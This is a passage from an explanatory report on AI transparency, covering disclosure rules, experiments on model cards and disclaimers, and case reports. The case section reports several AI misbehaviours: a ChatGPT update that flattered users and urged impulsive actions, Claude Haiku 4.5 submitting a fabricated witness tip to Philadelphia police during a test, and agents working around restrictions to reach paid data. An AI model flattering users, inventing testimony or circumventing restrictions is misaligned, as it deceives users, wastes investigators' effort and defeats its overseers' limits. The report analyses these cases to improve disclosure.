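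The FDA is only a partial substitute because it reviews AI tools that count as medical devices, and many of the decision aids inside record software don't. According to AMIA, FDA guidance from 2026 further narrows the agency's oversight of such software.

Even when the FDA reviews a tool, its public summary may not contain much that a hospital needs. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the summaries of 692 AI devices the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 46% gave detailed results of performance studies, 3.6% reported participants' race or ethnicity, and about 18% reported their ages. The companies may have sent the FDA far more than the summaries show, so the agency's reviews were not necessarily poor. But a hospital has only the summary and whatever the vendor chooses to add. On paper, HTI-1 required much more information about the people in the data.

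### What low use would show

Suppose a hospital's AI committee reads a sepsis model's attributes once, before buying the model, which then produces 50,000 alerts. If the software logged each time someone opened the attributes, it would record one reading for 50,000 alerts. That would look like almost total neglect, even though the one reading could have affected every patient's care. If the committee is the main reader, we should expect low use by clinicians, and it doesn't show that the information is useless.

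ONC added to the confusion about who the information was for. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the new requirements as helping clinicians get information, while the rule itself guaranteed access only to a limited group of users. In its repeal proposal, ONC did consider hospitals as organisations, and concluded that it had been wrong to assume the attributes would help them choose tools. But it based this conclusion on a lack of published evidence after one year. Such evidence was unlikely to appear, because the decision-support requirements did not oblige companies to count who opened the attributes or hospitals to record whether the attributes had changed a purchase.

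Researchers would need to compare hospital committees' decisions to show that disclosure was useless. They could give some committees the attributes of several tools and others only the vendors' usual material, then see whether the first group chose better tools or ran more local tests. If committees read the attributes carefully and still chose no better, the case for repeal would be strong.

The evidence of poor design is more direct. A company could leave out results from other hospitals and choose its own measure of accuracy, and nobody checked its answers. A better form for a sepsis tool would define when a prediction counts as early enough and give the number of alerts and missed cases per 1,000 patients at several thresholds. AMIA suggests a central or public collection of cards, which would make products easier to compare and save each hospital some work.

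Clinicians need something much shorter, such as a note beside the score that about one alert in eight is correct at this hospital. The developer can't write that note without local results. For the same reason, disclosure could never have fully solved the problem at Michigan Medicine, where only a test on the hospital's own patients showed how many alerts were false.

A hospital with no data analysts may be unable to run such a test or interpret 31 attributes, however well the form is designed. The survey by Nong and colleagues suggests that poorer hospitals are more often in this position. They would probably gain more from an independent body that tests common tools and publishes the results than from a longer form.

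A Medicare pilot shows that outside checking can reveal how an AI tool performs in use. The pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve some treatments in advance, and pays vendors partly from the savings on refusals. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases, which means they overturned more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The public learned this because the government kept records and a campaign group sued for documents about the pilot. A description of the tool written before its release could not have included those figures.

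From 28 December, hospitals that want the attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises writing all 31 into purchase contracts and requiring new answers with every model update. If many hospitals do this, it would be better evidence that they value the information than anything gathered while disclosure was compulsory. Small hospitals that don't may simply be unable to make a large vendor agree.

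## Experiments on whether readers understand and act on what they are told

The dispute over the US hospital rule was largely about whether anyone had opened the source attributes. But a recruiter who opens the integrator's notice still has to find the figure for Polish applications, understand that the tool puts about one qualified applicant in five below the line, and act on it, for example by reading those applications in full. Experiments can measure whether readers find information, understand it and change their decisions because of it, but good results on one of these don't guarantee good results on the others.

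Researchers have proposed many more kinds of documentation than they have tested. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 documentation frameworks, and only eight had evidence from practical use. Early projects focused on the document itself. Crisan and colleagues (2022) made an interactive model card, and Bhat and colleagues (2023) built DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to document a model as they work on it. More recent studies have looked at readers, but seldom at their decisions.

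### A reorganised model card

In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 217 kinds of information from the documentation of 240 popular AI projects and sorted them into eight sections. They then asked 23 people in the US, Australia and China who develop or use language models to compare this layout with the original documentation of three models. Not everyone answered every question.

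| Model | Preferred the new layout for quick understanding | Would consult the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Medical | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Creative | 19 of 20 | 20 of 21 |
| All answers | 93.5% | 96.8% |

The margins are very large, but they show only which layout people liked. The study did not test participants on the contents of the cards or ask them to choose a model, so it measured none of the three outcomes directly. Participants worked from snapshots of the documentation, and everyone saw the cases and the two versions in the same order. The published range for the first pooled figure, 84.6% to 97.5%, treats 62 answers as if they came from 62 people, when about 21 people gave three each. Yang and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge most of these limits.

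Their framework also scores how complete a card is. Each item's weight is the share of the 240 projects that already document it, and a section is sufficient once the weights of its completed items add up to a set threshold. If 216 projects named a licence and 12 gave error rates by language, the licence would have a weight of 0.9 and the error rates a weight of 0.05. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights don't measure importance, but they advise developers to complete the heaviest items first. A developer who did so and stopped at the threshold could leave out the subjects that audits of model cards found missing.

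The reorganisation also shortened seven documents by about 38% on average without dropping any facts, and this may matter more to readers.

### Recommending or rejecting a system

In a larger experiment, reported in *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant read about two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. They got a full impact assessment report for one system and a card condensing the same content for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email recommending or opposing the system. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document a participant had used, scored the emails from 1 to 5.

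| Readers | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who had the report. Yet only 58% of the developers and the experts, and 70% of the public, preferred the card. Some participants thought it was too simple for a complex decision. Readers' preferences may therefore be a poor guide to how much a document helps them, which is another reason to be cautious about the near-unanimous results for the reorganised model card.

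The scores mainly measure whether readers found facts and used them. An email scored well if it was specific to the system, took a clear position and discussed matters such as risks and mitigations. Those matters were also headings on the card, so a participant could score well by working down it. An email could get top marks whichever side it took, and the researchers did not compare how often people rejected a system after reading the card and after reading the report. The card may not have changed which verdict people reached, although it clearly helped them argue for it.

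Short documents can also have a drawback for the company that publishes them. Bogucka and colleagues cite a test by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading it.

### A label beside the choice

In another experiment, readers did have to choose a model. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people in the UK two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. About half of the participants also saw an energy label like those on household appliances, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one. Only 4.7% of people without the label chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who saw it. (The paper's chi-squared statistic, 269.63, doesn't match these figures, which give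 about 65, but a difference this large would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.)

The label had several advantages over a sentence on page 11 of a system card. Participants saw it at the moment of choosing, already knew the scale, and could compare both options on it. They also had little to lose by their choice, because they were paid £1 for about ten minutes and nothing depended on the model's answers. An employer choosing a hiring tool has many more facts to weigh, so a similar label would probably have a smaller effect.

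Both models were GPT-4o mini, but people who had seen the label and chosen the efficient model were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower than those who chose the other. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, although participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If they are right, admitting a weakness in one area may make customers think less of a vendor's product in general, which gives the vendor another reason not to disclose it.

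### What people think a model knows

People who use a chatbot rarely see a model card, so they judge an answer mostly by how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people in the US do this. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

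The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, a probability that is calculated from the model's output and not normally shown to users. The table gives the AUC, the measure also used for the sepsis model, here for telling right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Internal confidence | People reading the usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
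| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how closely people's confidence matched the accuracy of the answers. They grouped the ratings by confidence, compared the average rating in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps. If people give 100 answers a 90% chance of being right and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the average gap was about 29 points, whether or not people thought they knew the subject well. On the multiple-choice questions, most of this error was overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right, so people used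 to a more reliable chatbot would naturally expect too much of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations they showed to 179 of the participants. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and its explanation was long, short or missing. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

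Steyvers and colleagues simulated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They took ratings they had already collected and kept only those where the wording and the model's confidence agreed. People's confidence was then more accurate, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. The researchers did not test a chatbot that words its answers this way.

Better understanding did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make participants' answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

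Recruiters are in a better position because they can read the application. A note that the tool is unsure about a particular score might therefore improve their decisions more than similar notes improved quiz answers, if they have the time and authority to act on it.

The note would also have to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A hiring tool with the same fault would overstate its confidence on difficult applications, where a recruiter most needs a warning.

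### How often chatbots add medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

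The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also tested all the models in early 2025, so the figures compare models of different ages, not the answers people received in each year. But disclaimers also declined within one company's products, from 16.5% of GPT-4's answers to none of GPT-4.5's.

The paper reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is doubtful because the paper also gives rates of 26% to 69% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on different kinds of image, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

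A newer study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), found disclaimers more often, in 11% of 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. This doesn't mean that disclaimers have returned, because the two studies got very different results even for the same model. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 12% of its answers to people describing themselves and 24% of its answers to people describing a relative. The model may have changed between the studies, but differences in the questions and the counting method could easily account for much of the gap.

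The rate of disclaimers depends heavily on the task. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test of chatbots on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, reports disclaimers in 97% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1% to 2% for late-2024 OpenAI models on chest X-rays and skin images.

How often models add disclaimers also varies greatly between current models. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, 21 of the 41 models added a disclaimer to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91%. When people described their own symptoms, the rate was 40% for Grok 4.6, 2% for Claude Fable 5 and 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that builds a health product on one of these models can't assume that the disclaimers will still appear after it switches to another.

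Chatbots that don't mention their own limits still usually advise people to see a professional. Flathers and colleagues found such advice in 85% of answers overall, and in 95% of answers to patients and relatives. The counting software may have overcounted, since it found this advice in 85% of a sample in which human readers found it in 74%. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models from 2024 and 2025, and 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional. The advice was firmer when the case was more urgent.

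Telling someone to see a doctor today is more useful than telling them that a chatbot isn't a doctor, because it gives them something to do. But chatbots may tell patients less about treatment options than they tell clinicians. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%. Patients who didn't know to ask about medication were much less likely to hear about it, like the buyers who didn't know what to ask a vendor.

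### Whether people ignore constant warnings

One argument against putting a disclaimer on every answer is that people stop noticing a message they see all the time. Another is that a warning on every answer can't help anyone decide which ones to check.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If every answer has a warning, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is what a user would have expected without the warning. If the chatbot instead warns about 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, an answer with a warning has a 47% chance of being wrong, and one without has about a 2% chance. The user can then check 170 answers instead of 1,000 and still catch most of the errors.

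This calculation supports selective warnings even if people read every word. The experiment that most directly tests whether they stop reading is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages about medicine, finance and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in small or bold type, or with no disclaimer. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference.

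Todkar interprets the low rating for banners above the AI passages, 3.11, as a sign that people have learned to ignore them. But participants also reported being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, so their ratings are not a reliable measure of its effect. Each participant saw only about ten passages in one sitting, so the experiment couldn't show how attention fades over weeks of use. One participant's comment suggests a different problem. The disclaimer increased that person's confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limitations.

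The quiz experiment provides some evidence on the other side, since people became less confident when a model wrote that it was not sure. But the wording in that experiment changed from question to question, so participants had more reason to keep reading it than users who see the same disclaimer every time.

A field experiment at a Chinese public hospital provides stronger evidence that people respond to repeated cautions. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment, in a trial covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached cautions to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

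| Outcome of the visit | Without access | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received a prescription | 87% | 4.6 percentage points lower |
| Visit included a diagnostic test | 23% | 2.7 percentage points higher |

Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only these users, prescriptions among them fell by about 27 percentage points (4.6 divided by 0.17). The changes were mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, which suggests that patients brought the chatbot's advice into the consultation.

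These patients evidently did not ignore the chatbot's constant caution. But Chen and colleagues randomised access to the chatbot, not the cautions, so something else in the conversations may have caused part of the effect. The cautions also described the side effects and risks of particular treatments, which is more informative than saying that AI can make mistakes. And most patients would have used this chatbot only once or twice, so they had little time to grow tired of it.

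The evidence therefore fits better with the view that people respond to a warning about the decision in front of them than with the view that they ignore all frequent warnings. For the hiring tool, a note beside a Polish application would be better than a line at the bottom of every screen.

### Following a document to a real decision

These experiments differ in what they measured and in how much depended on the reader's decision.

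| Study | What it measured | What readers had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Preferred layout | Nothing |
| Bogucka and colleagues | Use of facts in an email, and speed | Whether to support an invented system |
| Klesel and Messer | Choice of model | Which model to try for a few minutes |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Understanding of reliability, and accuracy of answers | The answer to a quiz question |
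| Todkar | Self-reported trust and influence | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues | Prescriptions and tests | Real medical care |

Only the hospital experiment followed people to a decision with serious consequences, and its patients received advice from a model rather than information about one. None of the six experiments shows whether an employer that reads a better model card buys a different hiring tool, sets a different cut-off or gives recruiters more time to check the results.

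A trial of cut-offs could start with an inexpensive laboratory experiment. Researchers could describe the classifier for forged certificates to personnel managers and give half of them only its overall accuracy of 99%. The other half would get both error rates and the table showing how many alerts are correct. Each manager would decide what recruiters should do after an alert. The researchers could compare the two groups' decisions and, because the right probabilities are known, also check whether the managers had understood the figures.

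Real purchases are harder to study because each organisation makes so few of them. Suppose half of all buyers currently test a tool on their own data, and researchers want to know whether a better document raises this to 65%. They would need about 170 buyers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. No single employer could provide that many, but the more than 300 public bodies that have used the GovAI Coalition's form would nearly be enough.

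Choices within an organisation are much more frequent. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university, uses model cards to decide which models to offer and to help people choose between them. It covers one institution's practice and has no comparison group. A similar institution could show some users a card listing each model's known weaknesses and others a plain description, then record which model each user picked for each task.

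Researchers would also need to check the results of those choices, because a changed decision isn't always a better one. Chen and colleagues could not say whether the fall in prescriptions was good for patients, since some of the medicines may have been necessary. In a trial of the hiring tool, a warning that led recruiters to read every Polish application might help them find qualified people they would otherwise have missed, or it might take time away from the other applications. The researchers would have to count how many qualified applicants in each language the employer wrongly rejected.

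## Case reports of model changes, undisclosed components and failures after release

Most of the experiments on readers used invented products or low-stakes decisions. Case reports cover real products, and some record the day on which each party learned something. They can show that a kind of failure happens and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because the public hears mainly about problems that somebody noticed and a company then explained. They also can't show whether a better document would have helped, because nobody can rerun the events with one. The five cases in this section, from 2025 and 2026, draw largely on the companies' own statements, so the basic facts are fairly reliable, but the companies' explanations are less so.

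### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI often changes the model behind ChatGPT without changing the model's name. It launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

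| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Its tests and a small trial with users looked good, but some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Went ahead |
| 24–25 April | It expected the change to be fairly subtle | Released the update without announcing it |
| 27 April | Two days of use had shown that the behaviour was wrong | Changed the system prompt late that night |
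| 28 April | The problem needed more than a new prompt | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | It had a provisional explanation | Published it, a few days after a shorter statement |

During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them in several ways and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked helpful alone together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

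ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Those who asked it for personal advice, a use OpenAI admitted it had not focused on, had the greatest need to know about the changes. Release notes were the obvious place to tell them, because OpenAI publishes system cards only for big launches. The company conceded that its notes had contained too little about the changes.

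OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so even thorough release notes on 25 April could not have included a warning about it. But OpenAI could have mentioned the new use of ratings and the testers' unease in the notes, which would have given people a reason to watch for a change in tone.

OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain the known limitations of each. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise about updates. All 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index publish a change log, but this doesn't show how informative the logs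 are.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured unannounced changes in GPT-4 by putting the same questions to its March and June versions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it made more formatting mistakes in code. The researchers traced part of the fall in accuracy to the June version's weaker response to requests to reason step by step, so the model had not necessarily lost the ability to identify primes. Either way, integrators would have had a problem, because instructions that worked in March no longer worked in June.

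### Fixed versions and retirement notices

Developers commonly offer fixed versions of a model through their APIs, each with its own date or number. An integrator that specifies one in its software keeps the same model until the developer retires it, a protection that ChatGPT's users generally lack.

A fixed version only postpones the change, so the length of the retirement notice matters. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool needs three weeks to rerun its tests on English and Polish applications and two weeks to fix any problems, and has promised employers four weeks' warning. It would need nine weeks' notice from the developer. With only 30 days, it would have to skip the tests or break its promise.

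Many large developers don't explain how they number and retire versions. An integrator choosing between two similar models could therefore reasonably prefer the one with a written notice period, even if it scores slightly lower on benchmarks.

Fixing the model version doesn't prevent changes to other parts of the system, such as prompts and filters. OpenAI's first remedy in April 2025 was a new system prompt, which changed ChatGPT's behaviour without changing the model. An integrator that writes its own system prompt controls that prompt, but a company that buys a finished assistant has to ask its supplier about changes to the prompts and filters as well as the model.

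### Composer 2 and its unnamed base model

Cursor sells a code editor that uses AI models to write and change software. It offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI and also competes with both companies. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, describing it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". VentureBeat reported that the announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI.

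A developer called Fynn found this out within hours by relaying the traffic between the editor and Cursor's servers through a program and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request. Other users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By 21 March, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, had confirmed the use of Kimi.

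Robinson added that most of the work was Cursor's own. As eWeek reports it, about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base model, whereas The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the quarter as a share of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Customers cannot learn from either version which behaviours came from Kimi. The bird-classifier experiment suggests that a base model could matter a great deal even if it accounted for a small share of the computing power.

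Cursor reported that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's internal benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who didn't know that Kimi was the base model had no reason to ask how much of the 17-point gain came from Kimi and how much from Cursor's training.

If customers had known the model's name, a security team could have looked up known weaknesses in Kimi K2.5, and a company with a rule about Chinese models could have applied that rule. Customers also need to know which model they are using before they can consider whether their code is sent to its developer, though running a downloaded model doesn't in itself send it there.

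One line in a model card or an AI bill of materials would have been enough to disclose the earlier model that Composer was built on. The documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice also has an entry for earlier models, but the form is meant for companies that build a model into their own systems. Most of Cursor's customers only use Composer to write software, so they might never have seen the form even if it had been completed correctly.

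Cursor later released Composer 2.5, which is also based on Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names the base model but lists details of Cursor's additional training as undisclosed.

Fynn's discovery depended on a readable identifier passing through the user's own computer. If Cursor had used a different label and translated it on its servers, Fynn would have found nothing with the same method. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how many other products have an unnamed base model.

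### Voting answers and the route to the model

People use Anthropic's Claude through the company's own app, Claude.ai, and through products that integrators build with its API. The safeguards can differ between the two. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) described three measures for the US midterm elections that are relevant to ordinary voters' questions.

| Measure | Could it correct a wrong registration deadline? | What an integrator would have to do |
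|---|---|---|
| Instructions on political neutrality in Claude.ai's system prompt | No, since they concern balance | Write its own |
| A banner on Claude.ai linking to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting guide | Not in the answer, but the voter could check | Build something similar |
| Web search, when switched on | Yes, if the model finds and uses a current page | Make sure that search is on |

The third column follows from how the measures work. Anthropic's post says that the prompt and the banner apply to Claude.ai, so a careful integrator could work out that its product would lack them. The post doesn't list what integrators should add. An older, undated Anthropic page also treats the ways of reaching Claude separately. It mentions changes to prompts on claude.ai, audits of how customers use the API, and cooperation with Amazon and Google over people who use Claude through their clouds.

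On 26 October, a week before the election, a US non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good published an interim test of seven AI products. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test covered 151,872 answers about 63 close races, with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a step. One in three of Claude's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

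According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

If the testers are right, the route made little difference to accuracy. That would be plausible for the neutrality instructions and the banner, neither of which changes a date in an answer, but more surprising for web search. In Anthropic's test of search with more than 600 questions, Opus 4.7 used it 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 used it 95% of the time. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't contradict Gardner's figures. Settling this would require putting the same questions to the same model on the same day by both routes, with search on and off.

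In the Las Vegas Sun, researchers described testing five models with about 50 experts before the 2024 election. They used the developer interfaces (APIs) and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They defended the choice because other companies build their services on APIs. Tests through an API are a good guide to what those companies receive, but not to what Claude.ai users see.

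Integrators can make the opposite mistake and expect the API to behave like the developer's chat app. The maker of the hiring tool might like a model's careful answers in the app, then build on the API without the instructions and search that produced them. Published tests and statements about safeguards therefore need to specify both the model and whether it was accessed through the app or the API.

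OpenAI took a similar approach to Anthropic's, but put official data into the product. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, the group behind TurboVote. OpenAI made the data available across languages. This may matter because the seven products in Gardner's test refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

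Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. In December, Anthropic concluded in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. This conclusion and the error rate that testers found could both be correct, because a voter could have received a wrong answer along with a referral to a reliable source.

### A classifier card that published its weak result

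Online platforms look for images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have identified, and by using classifiers to estimate whether a new image shows abuse. Only a few such classifiers are widely used, and their makers have published very little about how well they work.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier of this kind together with a model card. Working with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children allowed OpenAI to train and test the classifier on restricted material from past cases. The card covers the classifier's structure, intended use, categories, data and limitations. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) singles out the card's results by estimated age, race and sex.

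The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. At these rates, it would miss 387 of every 1,000 images in the first group, roughly two and a half to four times as many as the 97 to 155 it would miss in the others. A platform can expect these rates only if the images it receives resemble the test images. Rodriguez and colleagues also caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to.

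Platforms need such figures before they connect a classifier to anything, and the card came out in the same month as the classifier. It gives detailed results on precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, and recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier flags. A platform can use them for at least three decisions:

- It can choose how high a score has to be before an image counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more abuse but sends more innocent pictures to the people who check them.
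- It can estimate how many reviewers it needs. As with the forged certificates, it also has to know how common such images are among its own uploads.
- It can decide what to do with images that the classifier doesn't flag. After reading the results by race, a platform has good reason not to treat them all as safe, and could add a second classifier or send more user reports straight to a person.

The right choice depends on the use. If investigators use the scores to decide which reported images to examine first, a missed image may wait longer but still get examined. If a social network uses them to filter uploads, a missed image can appear online. The card gives investigators and social networks the same error rates, and each has to work out the consequences for its own use.

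Rodriguez and colleagues give no example of a platform changing a threshold or its staffing because of the card, which was only days old when they wrote. They expect disclosure to help partly because publicity has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. One of the five, Margaret Mitchell, also led the 2018 paper that proposed model cards, so their support for the cards is unsurprising. But the card is useful for setting thresholds because of its contents, regardless of their support.

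The card also puts OpenAI at a disadvantage. Other makers of these classifiers don't publish comparable results, so a platform can't tell whether their products miss more or fewer images of Black children. A hasty buyer might reject the product with a known gap and choose one with a larger, unpublished gap. Rodriguez and colleagues want every provider to investigate such differences. A large platform could help by refusing to buy any classifier that lacks results in the same form.

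### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Some people who need information about a model are outside its value chain. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia Police Department asked for information about an unsolved killing. The model filled in the page's form as if it were a witness, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

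| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip, and the website marks it as spam | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report that doesn't name the department | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police confirmed that they knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them and that the website had never forwarded the tip. No detective spent time on it, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

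Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to notice what had happened and the other nine to tell outsiders. A rule requiring companies to notify outsiders within, say, three days of discovering an incident would have brought the notification forward by less than a week, while checking the test logs every day could have brought it forward by more than two months.

The police had not bought, built or used the model, so they could not have received this warning through its documentation. They needed a direct notice with the date and text of the submission so that they could find and discard it. They depended entirely on Anthropic for that notice, because the message did not identify its author as software. An officer who read it and became suspicious would not have known which company to call.

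The instructions for the test had also failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions. They didn't ban filling in and sending forms, and they left the model to decide which submissions were destructive. Software that blocked every submission would have been safer than a more careful list of banned actions.

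This case also mattered to integrators, because Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5 to businesses, some of which may use it to operate websites. From 9 October, they could read about the behaviour in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the incidents into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Anthropic presents the report as part of an effort to publish findings about its models' behaviour between system cards. When a model is already on sale, publishing this way is more useful than waiting for the next card.

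The report leaves out the names of the organisations and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions make it harder for an integrator to tell whether its own product could have the same problem.

Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing its training, briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It rated the real-world impact as minimal, which fits the facts in Philadelphia, where a spam filter largely limited the impact.

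### How information gets back to developers

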